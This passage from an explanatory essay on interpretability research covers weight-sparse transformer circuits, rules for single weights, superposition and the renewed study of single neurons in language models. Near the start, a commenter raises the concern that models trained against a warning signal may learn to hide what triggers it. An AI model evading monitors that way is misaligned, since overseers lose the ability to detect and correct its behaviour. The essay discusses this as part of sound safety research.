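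A commenter on the essay questions whether the goal makes sense, arguing that no person could hold all the details of a large model in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change the answer. Ambitious researchers could settle for a well-supported answer, but the commenter doubts that this would differ much from the pragmatic approach. Another commenter argues for continuing because models trained against a warning signal may learn to hide whatever triggers it, and a deeper explanation might be harder to evade.

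### Training a model with few connections

Gao's own route is to train models that are easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer entries, until only about 1 in 1,000 weights in the sparsest models was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many entries.

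The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, a search deleted as many units as it could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the right token. The units are single neurons, single channels within an attention head, and single entries that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, all much smaller than a whole head.

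One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. On a line that begins print("hello, it works as follows:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
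3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value and copies it to the last token. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative one raises the score of a single mark.

This explanation covers what every unit does and how the units combine, which the explanation of the 26-head circuit for the Mary-and-John task did not do. The task here is also easier, since the model only has to copy one of two signals.

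A second circuit provides a better test of the method because the explanation predicted unexpected mistakes. The model has to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. Roughly,

depth signal = open brackets so far ÷ tokens so far

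Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as flat, and it did, even with the rest of the network running. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment caused the opposite error, making the model treat a flat list as nested. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may well use a similar method.

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had on average about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. But the team interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, the units were only partly interpretable.

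The testing was also less strict than it could have been. Gao and colleagues ablated everything outside each circuit using averages over all the training text. This is more demanding than averaging over similar prompts, as Wang and colleagues did for the Mary-and-John task, because the circuit must also supply whatever the prompts have in common. Removing the circuit did severe damage. Still, the team writes that only some form of causal scrubbing could give full confidence in the circuits, and it reports no such test. By Gao's account, these circuits would also score zero on the strongest measures.

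The largest drawback is that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an equally capable dense one. Making a model sparser at a fixed size makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both interpretability and capability, but the team has struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team doesn't expect the method ever to produce a frontier model. Gao hopes instead for an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, and then for one as capable as GPT-2.

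Sparse models might also help explain dense ones. The team trained a sparse model alongside "bridges", simple maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. These results show that the two models represent some of the same information, but they don't yet show that the models process it in the same way.

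### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore looked for short rules that describe when a single weight matters across all of a model's training text. For example, one weight in a sparse model matters near words about speech, such as "called" and "shouted".

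They automated the search. A program sets the weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules as short pieces of code. To score a rule, the program removes the weight everywhere except where the rule applies and measures how much of the damage disappears:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only where the rule applies − normal loss) ÷ (loss without the weight − normal loss)

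It then keeps the weight only where the rule does not apply and calculates the same fraction, called the inverse. The score is the lower of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. For example, if the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010, a loss of 2.002 with the weight kept only where the rule applies gives a recovery of 0.8. A loss of 2.009 with the weight kept only elsewhere gives an inverse of 0.1, so the score is the lower of 0.8 and 0.9, which is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions.

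The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights with a rule that passed. The last column counts only weights whose rule passed reliably over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
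| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text. Sparsity raised the share of explained weights from 1.5% to 9.6%. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. Many of those weights hardly affect the predictions, but only about a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights had a reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

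### Why researchers moved away from neurons

The other route is to return to the neurons of ordinary models. Researchers had moved away from these partly because of superposition. A space with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can fit in a third feature if it tolerates some overlap. With two neurons, it could represent three features as

A = (1, 0), B = (−½, ½√3), C = (−½, −½√3)

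To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the neurons' values by that feature's direction and adds the results. If only A is present, the check gives 1 for A and −½ for B and C, and setting negative values to zero removes the overlap. If A and B are both present, each check gives only ½. The scheme therefore works well as long as the features rarely occur together, and with thousands of dimensions a network could represent many more features than it has neurons.

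In this example the first neuron responds to all three features, so it has no single meaning. If real networks work this way, researchers first have to find the feature directions. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are meant to do that, though they add errors of their own.

### The return to neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition in neurons. Some of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Cammarata had studied with Olah. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. When Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated concepts to save space.

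Cammarata gives preliminary figures for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures of jobs make sense given the neuron's history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

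*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) supplied more systematic evidence. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP neurons. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations raised the loss by 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and another model used the descriptions to simulate each neuron's strong activations. The simulations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The team accepts that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

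A rise of 2.9% may not be small. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the same relative increase would equal losing between 18% and 73% of the training compute. The conversion will differ for a larger model, but the weak activations probably contain more than noise.

Anthropic published related findings the same month. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, most of which represent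 something related to the fact.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests neurons on practical tasks. Selected neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than trained classifiers, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. Readable neurons can therefore be useful to pragmatic researchers even if nobody ever explains a whole model.

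Several researchers objected to the enthusiasm for Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture. Hilton estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far. The paper by Tigges and colleagues, which came out after these comments, partly answers Potts's objection but not Hilton's.

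In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the forum user testingthewaters also criticises the choice of text, asking whether the descriptions still work on nonsense, attempts to bypass safety training, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Descriptions that work only on familiar text would help least with unusual behaviour, which safety researchers care about most.

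### From readable neurons to a readable program

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, researchers would still have to explain how the neurons work together. A pseudonymous group measured how many neurons that might involve in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). For 23 open models, the group counted how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%:

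| Model family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but the number they need still rises. In the largest Gemma model, 286,000 neurons form about 40 billion pairs. The neurons in most pairs presumably have little effect on each other, but researchers still have to find out which pairs matter for every kind of text. Much smaller circuits can explain a narrow choice, such as making a verb agree with its subject, because they don't have to preserve everything else the model predicts.

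The connections may also be harder to interpret than the neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks that features mostly don't overlap in neurons but do overlap in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more. If Linsefors is right, a neuron with a clear meaning could still receive its input as a mixture of many overlapping signals. Descriptions of neurons also leave out attention.

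The dispute over addition is a small example of the problem. Researchers found simple rules for most of the important neurons but still disagree about how those neurons combine. Similarly, ARC's descriptions of single neurons in its 432-parameter network did not explain the network's accuracy.

Sparse models have fewer connections and units that are easier to read, so they should be the easiest models in which to work out a program from the units. This looks possible for the circuit that closes quotation marks. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think they could have found the circuit without choosing a task first. The bracket-counting circuit, together with the parts they left out of its description, has 1,500 such connections, and they doubt anyone could trace it without knowing what to look for.
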